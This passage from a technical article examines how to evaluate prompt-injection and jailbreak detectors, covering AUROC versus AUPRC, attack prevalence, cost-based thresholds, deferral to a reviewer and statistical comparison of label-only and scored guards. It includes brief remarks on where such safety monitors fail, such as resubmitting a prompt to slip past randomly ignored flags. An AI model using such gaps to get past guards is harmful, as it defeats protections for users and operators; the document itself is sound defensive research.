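In October 2026, researchers at eBay published *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), which tested four prompt-injection detectors on a dataset with the opposite imbalance. Of its 47,611 prompts, 41,981 (88.2%) were attacks. The detectors were the two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2; GPT-5.5, instructed to state the probability of an attack; and Jev, a commercial model that its maker, TypeSafe, trained to return calibrated probabilities.

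| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at a threshold of 0.5 | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 0.977 | 8.4% | 82.9% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.973 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.757 | 0.920 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.714 | 0.908 | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.882 | 1% | – | – |

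Random scores would get an AUPRC of 0.882 on this test, so a score of 0.920 is only 0.038 better than chance. A random ranking puts the same share of attacks and of benign prompts above any threshold, so its TPR equals its FPR. Precision then equals π, the share of prompts that are attacks, at every threshold, and so does the area under the precision-recall curve.

By AUPRC, Prompt Guard 2 86M is therefore only about a third of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one. At 1% FPR it caught 1.2% of the attacks, hardly more than the 1% that random flagging would catch. It did far better at the same FPR in Meta's own test and in Biswas's.

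At its default threshold, the model did worse than chance. It flagged 6.8% of the attacks and 10.0% of the benign prompts, so a flagged prompt was less likely to be an attack than a prompt picked at random. Its precision was still about 84% because nearly nine in ten prompts were attacks. Its AUROC is well above 0.5, so it must separate attacks from benign prompts much better at looser thresholds.

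The choice of datasets probably explains some of these results. About 86% of the attacks come from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, and 97% of the benign prompts come from PIDS-Bench. As a result, about 84% of the attack-benign pairs used to compute each AUROC compare a BIPIA attack with a PIDS-Bench prompt. Any difference between the two collections, such as length or format, can raise or lower the AUROC even if it is unrelated to whether a prompt is an attack. Lan and colleagues caution that the pooled results describe this mixture of datasets and aren't a universal ranking of the models.

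Precision changes the most when we recalculate the results for a realistic prevalence of attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 had a precision of about 98% in this test. With the same TPR and FPR but only one attack in 100 prompts, its precision would be 6%.

Lan and colleagues also report an AUROC for Prompt Guard 2 86M, which they calculated from the probability the model returns. PIDS-Bench omits the model's AUROC because, according to Shire and Kim, it exposes no continuous score.

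*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) shows how rare positives affect AUPRC. Luo and Gowda trained a simple word-based detector to recognise responses to successful jailbreaks and tested it on several models' output. Successful jailbreaks were rarer for Gemma than for the older, weaker DistilGPT2.

| Model behind the responses | Successful jailbreaks | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
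|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 16 | about 8% (inferred) | 0.702 | 0.180 |
| Gemma | 4 | about 2% | 0.670 | 0.051 |

Most of the drop in AUPRC from 0.180 to 0.051 comes from the lower prevalence, since the AUPRC is a little over twice the prevalence in both rows. The Gemma figures are also very imprecise because they are based on only four positives. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Luo and Gowda's conclusion that detection becomes substantially harder for better-aligned models.

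### The dispute over AUPRC

Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when one class is rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the example of a classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. Its precision is 0.6 on 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 0.33 on 5 positives and 15 negatives. A precision-recall plot clearly shows this drop. The ROC plot shows the same point both times, so a reader can easily miss that two thirds of the flags in the second case are wrong.

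They add that the test data should ideally have the same class distribution as the population. Few guard benchmarks meet this condition. On a test with 50% or 88% attacks, the precision-recall plot overstates the precision that a guard's users will see.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader claim that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing models whenever positives are rare. Their argument starts from two formulas. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen attack, and let *q*(*t*) be the share of all prompts that a guard flags with its threshold at *t*. Then

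$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

In the six-prompt example from the first section, only the jailbreak scored 0.4 ranks below a benign prompt. With the threshold at 0.4, the guard flags four of the six prompts and the FPR is 1/3. The FPR is zero at the other two jailbreaks' scores, so the average over the three is 1/9 and the AUROC is 8/9. For the AUPRC, we multiply the FPR of 1/3 by the benign share, 1/2, and divide by the flagged share, 4/6, which gives 1/4. The other two jailbreaks again contribute zero, so the average is 1/12 and the AUPRC is 11/12, as before.

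Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the formulas differ only in the division by *q*(*t*). Near the top of the ranking *q*(*t*) is small, so AUPRC gives false alarms there more weight. Here is a ranking of three jailbreaks (J) and three benign prompts (b), with the most suspicious first:

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| b J J b J b | 0.556 | 0.589 |
| J b J b J b (first pair corrected) | 0.667 | 0.756 |
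| b J J J b b (later pair corrected) | 0.667 | 0.639 |

Each correction swaps one jailbreak with the benign prompt just above it. AUROC rises by the same amount for either correction, while AUPRC rises more than three times as much for the one at the top of the ranking. Whether the top should count more depends on how someone will use the guard, not just on how rare jailbreaks are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, and AUROC when misses are worse or when nobody knows the application yet.

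There are reasons to use either AUROC or AUPRC for jailbreak guards. A missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm, which favours AUROC. But benign prompts are so numerous that a company needs a low FPR, so only the top of the ranking matters, which favours AUPRC. Reporting the TPR at the FPR the company can accept avoids having to choose between them.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly kept whichever small random change to the ranking most improved the chosen metric. Optimizing for AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while optimizing for AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Their tests on real data gave mixed results where the two groups had similar prevalence. A team that tunes a guard by AUPRC could likewise neglect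 a language in which attacks are rare.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly discuss what readers can learn about a finished classifier from a plot, while McDermott and colleagues discuss which single metric to use when choosing between models. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better under class imbalance, 167 of which cite no source for the claim.

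### Expected cost per prompt

Precision and AUPRC leave out how much each kind of error matters. If a missed attack costs *c*<sub>miss</sub> and a false alarm costs *c*<sub>FA</sub>, the expected cost per prompt is

$$\text{cost} = \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,c_{\text{FA}}$$

The formula needs one TPR and one FPR but no score, so it treats scored and label-only guards alike.

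This example uses two new invented guards and a prevalence of 1%. Guard A has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02, while Guard B has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. In 10,000 prompts, including 100 attacks, A misses 20 attacks and raises 198 false alarms, while B misses five and raises 990. The table shows the total cost for those prompts if a false alarm costs 1.

| Cost of a miss | No guard | Guard A | Guard B | Block everything |
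|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 218 | 995 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 398 | 1,040 | 9,900 |
| 53 | 5,300 | 1,258 | 1,255 | 9,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,198 | 1,490 | 9,900 |

B prevents 15 more misses than A but raises 792 more false alarms, or 52.8 for each miss prevented. B is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this break-even point rises to about 533. Two companies that agree on how bad a miss is can thus rightly choose different guards if attacks are rarer at one than at the other.

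A guard with low precision is still better than no guard if the attacks it catches would have done more harm than its false alarms do. At one attack in 1,000 prompts, the DeBERTa detector from PIDS-Bench raises about 13 false alarms for every attack it catches, so it is worth using if a missed attack does more harm than 13 false alarms.

A company may not know either the prevalence or the costs very well. It can combine them into one number between 0 and 1:

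$$w = \frac{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{FA}}}$$

The relative cost of a guard is then *w*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *w*)FPR. Plotting this against *w* gives a cost curve, one of the alternatives to the ROC plot that Saito and Rehmsmeier review. A label-only guard's cost curve is a straight line. As *w* goes from 0 to 1, guard A's cost rises from 0.02 to 0.20 and guard B's falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the lines cross at *w* = 0.35. To choose between them, a company only needs to decide whether its *w* is above or below 0.35, which is easier than estimating three quantities precisely.

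The harm from a missed attack also depends on whether the model behind the guard refuses it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared four guards' detection rates on harmful requests that a model refused and on those it answered. In all eight categories of harm, the guards taken together caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Llama Guard 3 caught none of the cyber-related requests that the model answered.

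Suppose a model would answer 50 of 100 attacks and refuse the rest, and a guard catches 80 of the 100. If the guard catches both kinds at the same rate, 10 of its 20 misses lead to harmful answers. If it catches refused attacks 1.5 times as often, it catches 48 of those and 32 of the others, so 18 of its 20 misses lead to harmful answers. The TPR is 80% in both cases, so a tester who can run the model should also report the TPR on the attacks the model would answer.

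The harm from a false alarm varies too. Shire and Kim note that a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing the request, whereas a prompt that a guard blocks never reaches the model. If a guard only logs its flags, a false alarm mainly wastes the reviewer's time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats alarms on computer networks this way. Because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, the paper proposes waiting-time policies. A chatbot company could similarly wait until a user has triggered several flags, although an honest user who often writes about security might trigger several too.

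### Allow, block or defer

A guard that outputs a score can also pass prompts with uncertain scores to a slower and better reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. Prompt Guard 2 or Jev automatically allowed or blocked the prompts with the most certain scores, and GPT-5.5 decided the rest. The team measured how many prompts GPT-5.5 had to review for the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks. They assumed costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review.

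| First detector | Sent to the reviewer | Attacks missed | FPR | Cost per prompt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 91.9% | 0.998% | 40.6% | 1.387 | 3.7 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 92.5% | 0.998% | 43.7% | 1.394 | 3.7 s |
| Jev | 92.6% | 0.943% | 45.8% | 1.349 | 3.9 s |

The first detectors saved hardly any work. Prompt Guard 2 86M missed most attacks and gave those it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1%, so the group of "uncertain" prompts had to be very large before it included enough of the missed attacks. Temperature scaling couldn't help because it keeps the prompts in the same order.

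The reviewer caused most of the false alarms. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold at 0.053 to avoid missing attacks. On the 1,000 prompts they used to set it, the reviewer caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of the benign prompts.

The costs depend heavily on the prevalence of attacks. The published values match the cost formula above, with an extra 0.5 for each review, at a prevalence of 88.2%. The next table compares the first system with simpler options at that prevalence and at 1%, assuming each detector's behaviour on attacks and on benign prompts stays the same.

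| Policy | Cost per prompt at 88.2% attacks | Cost per prompt at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 88.2 | 1.00 |
| Block everything | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M alone, threshold 0.5 | 82.2 | 1.03 |
| Jev alone, threshold 0.5 | 57.2 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 on every prompt, threshold 0.5 | 15.6 | 0.80 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M with the reviewer | 1.39 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

In eBay's test, blocking everything costs less than a tenth as much as the system with a reviewer. When 1% of prompts are attacks, the system is cheaper than blocking everything and might be the cheapest option in the table. Its cost at that rate is a range because the published share of reviewed prompts combines attacks and benign prompts. Prompt Guard 2 alone would cost slightly more than no guard. Lan and colleagues call their costs illustrative and warn against applying the results to real deployments.

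If a prompt has a probability *p* of being an attack, allowing it costs 100*p* on average and blocking it costs 1 − *p*. A perfect review costs 0.5 whether or not the prompt is an attack. Under their assumptions, review is therefore cheapest when *p* is between 0.5% and 50%. The system should allow the prompt below that range and block it above. The average prompt in eBay's test had an 88% chance of being an attack, so blocking it would have cost less than even a perfect review.

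This rule needs probabilities that are accurate for the company's own traffic. If a detector is calibrated on a test with 50% attacks, a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that the prompt is an attack. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are 99 times lower, so the same score means a probability of about 8%. With this corrected probability, the company should review a prompt that it would otherwise have blocked.

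Deferral works much better if the first stage can identify the cases it can't settle. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this in *HALLMARK* on a different task, checking whether a paper's references are real. A rule-based program looked up each reference and sent Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, only the ones it couldn't settle. Together they caught 99.0% of the false references with an FPR of 3.7%, whereas the language model alone caught 91.6% with an FPR of 16.1%. Kim and colleagues treat the combined result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

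A guard that returns only true or false can't mark a prompt as doubtful. A company can still send all flagged prompts to a reviewer, which removes false alarms but can't recover missed attacks. A reviewer could also check a random sample of the prompts that pass, which would catch few attacks but help estimate how many get through. Confidence levels give a company more options. With Amazon's guard, for example, it could block prompts rated HIGH, review those rated MEDIUM or LOW, and allow the rest.

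## Comparing a scored detector with a label-only detector

Some published comparisons left blanks for guards without scores, some used only the labels from every guard, and others tested only detectors that return a score.

| Comparison | Outputs used | Main metrics | Share of attacks | Who set the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Scores from three guards, severities from Azure, labels from GPT-4 | AUPRC, precision, recall, F1 | About 48% | Meta: 0.5 for scores, the best of six for Azure |
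| MoJE (IBM) | Scores from MoJE, ProtectAI and OpenAI, labels from Llama Guard and Azure | AUC, F0.5, precision, recall | 4.4% or 50.6% (inferred) | Mostly the guards' makers |
| BELLS | Labels | Detection rates, FPR | Doesn't affect the score | Mostly the guards' makers |
| GuardSet-X | Labels | Recall, FPR, F1 | 50% on the Instagram posts | The guards' makers |
| OpenAI's jailbreak check | Stated confidence | AUROC, recall at 1% FPR | 50% | OpenAI, on the test data |
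| Apple's reasoning study | Token probabilities, stated confidence | Accuracy, AUROC, recall at 1% FPR | Varies by dataset | Apple, for each dataset |
| Albany study | Scores from internal signals | AUROC, TPR at 1% and 5% FPR | Doesn't affect the metrics | The Albany team, on separate benign prompts |
| eBay study | Probabilities | AUROC, AUPRC, TPR at 1% FPR, cost | 88.2% | The eBay team |

Only the Llama Guard and MoJE tests compared scored guards with label-only ones. Neither adjusted a scored guard's threshold to match a label-only guard's FPR, so a difference in F1 or recall could come from the guards or just from their thresholds. In most of these tests, about half or more of the prompts were attacks.

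Only the scored detector's threshold can be adjusted, so the fairest comparison sets it to match the label-only guard. Computing an AUC from the guard's labels or trying to estimate the guard's hidden AUC doesn't work.

### An AUC computed from labels

Suppose a guard's labels are coded as 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged. Write *h* for its TPR and *f* for its FPR, and pick a random jailbreak and a random benign prompt. The jailbreak wins if the guard flags it and not the benign prompt, which happens with probability *h*(1 − *f*). The two tie if the guard flags both or neither. With half credit for ties,

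$$\text{AUC}_{\text{labels}} = h(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[hf + (1-h)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1+h-f}{2}$$

This is the balanced accuracy. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) proves the same result for any yes/no predictor and calls the metric potentially misleading.

For the six-prompt guard from the first section, the AUC from labels depends on the threshold. The jailbreaks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the benign prompts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AUROC is 0.889. With a threshold of 0.5, the TPR is 2/3 and the FPR is 1/3, so the AUC from labels is 0.667. With a threshold of 0.75, the FPR falls to zero and the AUC from labels rises to 0.833, although the guard still ranks the prompts in the same order.

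Giving ties half credit is a choice. Muschelli cites a 2006 paper by Fawcett, which describes a pessimistic curve that counts every tie as a loss, an optimistic one that counts every tie as a win, and the usual average of the two. The pessimistic curve has an AUC of *h*(1 − *f*). In Muschelli's example, a predictor with a TPR of 50/85 and an FPR of 32/84 has an AUC of 0.604 with half credit and 0.364 without it. Most of the software Muschelli tested, including Python's scikit-learn, returns 0.604, but Stata returns 0.604 from one command and 0.364 from another.

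The usual plot is also confusing because it joins the guard's one point to the corners with straight lines, as if the user could choose any point along them. Muschelli therefore prefers a step-shaped plot.

The MoJE results show what can go wrong when a table mixes the two kinds of AUC. The right-hand column below uses the TPRs and FPRs reconstructed earlier.

| Guard | AUC from scores (published) | AUC from labels |
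|---|---|---|
| MoJE | 0.995 | 0.951 |
| ProtectAI | 0.788 | 0.779 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.845 | 0.527 |
| Azure jailbreak endpoint | – | 0.719 |
| Llama Guard | – | 0.680 |

Cornacchia and colleagues were right to leave Azure's AUC cell blank. Filling it with 0.719 would have made Azure look well behind OpenAI, which has 0.845, even though Azure is far ahead when the two are compared by labels alone, with 0.719 against 0.527.

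### Bounds on AUROC from one operating point

A label-only guard's TPR and FPR still limit what its AUROC could be if its scores were visible. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> be the share of jailbreak-benign pairs that the hidden scores rank correctly among flagged prompts, and *v*<sub>0</sub> the same share among unflagged prompts. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = h(1-f) + hf\,v_1 + (1-h)(1-f)\,v_0$$

For a guard with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02, the AUROC is 0.784 + 0.016*v*<sub>1</sub> + 0.196*v*<sub>0</sub>. It ranges from 0.784, if the hidden scores misorder every pair within the two groups, to 0.996, if they order every pair correctly. The AUC from labels, 0.890, is halfway between these limits. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the same limits from the shape of the plot.

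The low end of that range is unlikely, since it requires a guard that ranks prompts backwards within each group. A common way to rule it out is to assume that the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. Under this assumption, a higher guard score always indicates higher odds of a jailbreak.

A concave curve can't dip below the straight lines from the guard's point to the two corners, so its area is at least (1 + *h* − *f*)/2. For the upper limit, draw a straight line with slope *s* that touches the curve at the guard's point. A concave curve can't rise above this line, and no ROC curve can rise above 1. The area lost is therefore at least a triangle in the top left corner, with height 1 − *h* + *sf* and width *f* + (1 − *h*)/*s*:

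$$\text{area lost} \geq \frac{(1-h+sf)^2}{2s}$$

The triangle is smallest when *s* = (1 − *h*)/*f*, where its area is 2*f*(1 − *h*). So, for a guard with a TPR of at least 0.5 and an FPR of at most 0.5,

$$\frac{1+h-f}{2} \;\leq\; \text{AUROC} \;\leq\; 1-2f(1-h)$$

For the guard with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02, the range is 0.890 to 0.992. Bounding the curve separately on each side of the point gives a looser upper limit of 0.995, which no single concave curve can reach. If the TPR is below 0.5 but still above the FPR, the line can't be as steep, because it would start below a TPR of zero. The upper limit is then 1 − *f*/(2*h*).

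A scored rival with an AUROC of 0.95 falls inside this range, so we can't tell which guard ranks prompts better. The label-only guard would also reach 0.95 if its hidden scores ranked about 78% of the pairs within each group correctly. The bounds can decide the comparison when the label-only guard is weaker. For example, a guard with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15 can't have an AUROC above 0.94 if its curve is concave, so the scored rival would rank prompts better.

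There is a good argument for wanting a concave ROC curve. Ghosal and Chen (2024), in *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*, point out that curves which dip below the chance line are suboptimal, because better points exist with the same sensitivity or specificity. But a vendor's hidden scores need not produce a concave curve. Stein, in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, separates "well-behaved" curves, which allow tighter bounds, from "pathological" ones.

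The Albany study includes a curve that badly violates the concavity assumption. The MTK detector caught 11.4% of SAA attacks against Llama 2 at an FPR of 5.4%. If a vendor had sold MTK with that threshold and hidden the scores, the concave bounds would have put its AUROC between 0.53 and 0.76. Its actual AUROC was 0.942, because detection jumped to 100% just beyond that threshold. Without assuming concavity, the bounds are 0.108 and 0.952, which include the true value but are too far apart to be useful.

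Confidence levels narrow the range. Xu and Tan (2026), in *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data*, give limits for any number of ordered groups. The lower limit counts only the pairs in which the jailbreak is in a higher group than the benign prompt, and the upper limit adds all the ties. Take the invented results for Amazon's four levels from the section on GuardSet-X:

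| What the tester records | Lowest possible AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged or not, at the medium setting | 0.728 | 0.993 |
| All four confidence levels | 0.829 | 0.980 |

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the NONE group, which holds 15% of the unsafe prompts and 90% of the safe ones. Adding levels doesn't help much if most prompts still share one of them. In Xu and Tan's medical example, which uses patients' age to separate two kinds of heart report, even six age groups leave a range of 0.666 to 0.818.

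Xu and Tan also calculate how informative the hidden scores would have to be to change a conclusion. They measure this by how much the scores would reduce squared error within a group, compared with predicting a 50% chance for each class. For the guard with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02, with equal weight on the flagged and unflagged groups, an AUROC of 0.95 requires an average reduction of at least 14%. This makes the assumption about the hidden scores explicit, but the labels aren't enough to test it.

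If the tester can run the model and read its token probabilities, as with Llama Guard, computing the real AUROC is better than any of these bounds.

### Matching the false-positive rate

Even a precise AUROC for the hidden scores would be of limited use to a customer who can't change the threshold. Comparing the two detectors' true positive rates at the label-only guard's own FPR avoids this problem. Muschelli similarly suggests comparing the binary predictor's sensitivity and specificity with those of the continuous predictor at its optimal threshold, but matching the FPR doesn't require a definition of "optimal."

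Suppose a company wants to compare a label-only guard with a scored detector:

1. Run the label-only guard on a large set of benign prompts, ideally from the company's own traffic. Say it flags 200 of 10,000, an FPR of 2%.
2. Run the scored detector on the same prompts and set its threshold so that it also flags 200.
3. Run both guards on a second set of benign prompts, without changing the threshold, to check that their FPRs are still close.
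4. Run both on the same 1,000 jailbreaks and compare the numbers caught.

The second benign set matters because the scored detector's threshold was chosen to give a 2% FPR on the first, while the label-only guard had no such adjustment. The benign prompts should also resemble the traffic the company expects, since thresholds often fail to transfer from one kind of prompt to another.

Suppose that at an FPR of 2%, the scored detector catches 800 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and the label-only guard catches 700. The scored detector then has the higher TPR, 80% against 70%. This result applies only to these attacks and this FPR, so it doesn't show which guard would be better at an FPR of 0.1%, where the label-only guard can't operate.

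If the detector outputs only a few distinct confidence values, ties can prevent an exact match. The tester should then report the nearest point on each side, rather than only the more convenient one.

### Testing the difference

Both guards screened the same jailbreaks, so a tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the results are:

| | Label-only guard catches it | Label-only guard misses it |
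|---|---|---|
| Scored detector catches it | 620 | 180 |
| Scored detector misses it | 80 | 120 |

The 620 jailbreaks that both guards caught and the 120 that both missed don't help to tell them apart. The evidence is in the 260 disagreements. If the guards were equally good at catching such jailbreaks, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, so we would expect about 130 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* and *c* as the two counts of disagreements,

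$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(180-80)^2}{260} \approx 38.5$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in TPR is about 7 to 13 percentage points. Ignoring the pairing, as if the two results came from separate sets of jailbreaks, would widen the interval to about 6 to 14 points.

With a tenth as many jailbreaks, the same rates are much weaker evidence. Suppose one guard catches 80 of 100 and the other catches 70, with 18 caught only by the first and 8 only by the second. An exact version of the test then gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. If the guards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13.

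The test assumes that the jailbreaks are independent, which is often false. The 500 published SAA prompts in the Albany study share a single request, and most of the jailbreaks in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* came from 76 templates. A guard that recognises a template may catch every prompt built on it, so a hundred such catches are closer to one observation than to a hundred. A simple remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single prompts when computing the confidence interval.

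The margin between two guards also isn't enough to run the test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six systems that judge whether a model's response shows a successful jailbreak. Four return a true/false verdict and two return a score, which Mu converted to labels with the developers' published thresholds. On one set of 330 responses, JADES was 95.2% accurate and StrongReject was 93.0% accurate, a difference of about seven responses. If JADES was right on seven responses that StrongReject got wrong, and never the reverse, the exact *p*-value would be 0.016. If the disagreements split 12 to 5 in JADES's favor, it would be 0.14. Publishing each system's verdict on each response would let readers run the test.

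### How many prompts a comparison needs

The match at 2% FPR is only as good as the estimate of the label-only guard's FPR. These are 95% confidence intervals for some typical results:

| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 80 of 100 jailbreaks caught | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 jailbreaks caught | 77% to 82% |
| 2 of 100 benign prompts flagged | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 20 of 1,000 benign prompts flagged | 1.2% to 3.1% |
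| 200 of 10,000 benign prompts flagged | 1.7% to 2.3% |

If the label-only guard flags 2% of only 1,000 benign prompts, its true FPR could be 1.2%. A scored detector with its threshold set for a 2% FPR might then catch more jailbreaks just because it flags more prompts overall. McNemar's test on the jailbreaks doesn't account for this, since it treats both thresholds as given.

A tester can check how much this uncertainty matters by setting the scored detector's threshold to match each end of the interval. If the detector still catches clearly more than 700 jailbreaks at an FPR of 1.2%, the conclusion holds. If it catches only 690 there, the tester needs more benign prompts. These are usually easy to collect, although someone has to check that they are benign.

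A result of zero is easy to overrate. As noted earlier, ruling out an FPR above 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no flags. That number comes from the chance of seeing no flags if the true FPR were 0.1%:

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The higher a detector's false positive rate (FPR), the less likely it is to flag none of 3,000 benign prompts. Zero flags therefore supports only an FPR below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, zero flags in *n* benign prompts gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. OpenAI's moderation service raised no false alarms on the 430 or so benign prompts in the MoJE test, which supports only an FPR below about 0.7%.

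Each guard's point on the ROC plot is thus better treated as a small rectangle, as wide as the interval for FPR and as tall as the interval for TPR. *Distribution-free confidence bounds for ROC curves* takes this approach for a threshold chosen from a measured curve, and warns that curves without such bounds may mislead when samples are small. Confidence is lower for the whole rectangle than for either interval. If each interval has a 95% chance of containing its true rate and the two samples are independent, the rectangle has only about a 90% chance of containing both rates.

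### Dominance and random mixing

No matching is necessary when one operating point dominates another, meaning that its TPR is at least as high, its FPR is at least as low, and at least one of the two is strictly better. The dominating guard is at least as good at any prevalence, however heavily misses and false alarms are weighted. In Mu's comparison, JADES had the highest recall and the lowest FPR of all six systems on both datasets, so it dominated the other five at the published thresholds. The datasets are small, though, and one of them comes from the paper that proposed JADES.

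In Meta's test, Llama Guard likewise dominated Azure's content safety service, but neither Llama Guard nor GPT-4 dominated the other. When neither detector dominates, a tester can match the thresholds or calculate the expected cost for a particular company.

Apart from price and speed, a scored detector is the better choice if any point on its curve dominates the label-only guard's point. In the example above, the scored detector has a setting with the same FPR and a higher TPR, so any company that would consider the label-only guard can do better with the scored one. A label-only guard that beats the scored detector at one FPR may still not suit every company. If the guard had caught 850 jailbreaks at an FPR of 2%, it would be the better choice at that rate, but a company that can accept only 0.1% would still need the scored detector.

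A guard with only a few settings may have none near the label-only guard's FPR. A tester can then interpolate by random mixing. Amazon's guard in the invented example has a TPR of 55% at an FPR of 1% on its low setting, and 75% at 3% on its medium one. If the company sends half of its prompts, chosen at random, through each setting, then

$$\text{FPR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3\%) = 2\%, \qquad \text{TPR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(55\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(75\%) = 65\%$$

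Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two settings. At an FPR of 2%, the mixture catches 65% of jailbreaks and the label-only guard catches 70%, so the label-only guard is slightly better there. Comparing the label-only guard with either fixed setting would not have shown which was better, because the low setting has fewer false alarms than the guard and the medium setting catches more jailbreaks.

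A company can also mix the label-only guard with one that flags nothing. For example, ignoring a random half of the label-only guard's flags lowers the FPR from 2% to 1% and the TPR from 70% to 35%. The low setting of Amazon's guard is better, with a TPR of 55% at the same 1% FPR.

Randomly mixing settings lets a tester calculate how guards compare at any false positive rate (FPR). It is a weak defence, though, because an attacker can send the same prompt again. If a company ignores half of all flags at random, a jailbreak that the guard always flags has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. A published table should therefore mark which points are real settings and which are mixtures.

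### Matching the true-positive rate

A tester can also set the scored detector to catch the same share of jailbreaks as the label-only guard and then compare false alarms. If the scored detector catches 70% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, the company blocks half as many honest users as it would with the label-only guard. This comparison suits a company that has to meet a fixed detection target.

*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) used this kind of match. PARDEN screens a model's responses instead of the prompts. It asks a language model to repeat the response and measures how similar the repetition is to the original. A model with safety training tends to refuse to repeat harmful text, so low similarity suggests a successful jailbreak. The similarity score has an adjustable threshold.

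The alternative was to ask the model directly whether the text was harmful. With Llama 2 and Mistral, the team could use the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as a score. Claude 2.1 returned only text, so its detector was label-only. For Claude, the team first set PARDEN to catch 90% of harmful texts and reported that point if it clearly dominated the label-only result. Otherwise, they lowered PARDEN's TPR to match the label-only detector's and compared the FPRs.

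| Harmful texts that Claude checked | Direct question: TPR, FPR | PARDEN: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions followed by Mistral | 63.9%, 4.17% | 63.9%, 1.27% |
| Harmful instructions followed by Llama 2 | 76.7%, 1.09% | 76.7%, 1.27% |
| Offensive statements from Mistral | 47.6%, 4.17% | 90.0%, 0.91% |
| Offensive statements from Claude | 69.2%, 2.72% | 90.0%, 1.09% |
| Offensive statements from Llama 2 | 63.8%, 1.09% | 90.0%, 1.09% |

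PARDEN is better in four of the five rows and worse in the second by a single false alarm. The published FPRs are all consistent with the 552 benign examples that the team collected, so 1.09% is six false alarms and 1.27% is seven. The 95% interval for six in 552 is about 0.4% to 2.4%, so the second row is better read as a tie. The gap in the first row, seven false alarms against 23, is harder to attribute to chance.

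The team's rule sets PARDEN's threshold on the same texts that provide the results, a weakness that anyone using this method should avoid. It makes the published TPR of 90% exact by construction. On new texts, the same threshold might catch 85% or 95% of the harmful ones. Choosing the threshold on one half of the harmful texts and measuring both rates on the other half would have shown how stable the threshold was.

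Separate data solve only part of the problem, because a threshold matched on TPR depends on the attacks in the sample. When attackers change their methods, the two guards may no longer catch equal shares of attacks, which would make comparing their false alarms unfair. A company can keep collecting benign prompts from its own traffic, but it can't collect future jailbreaks. Matching on FPR is therefore usually the better default.

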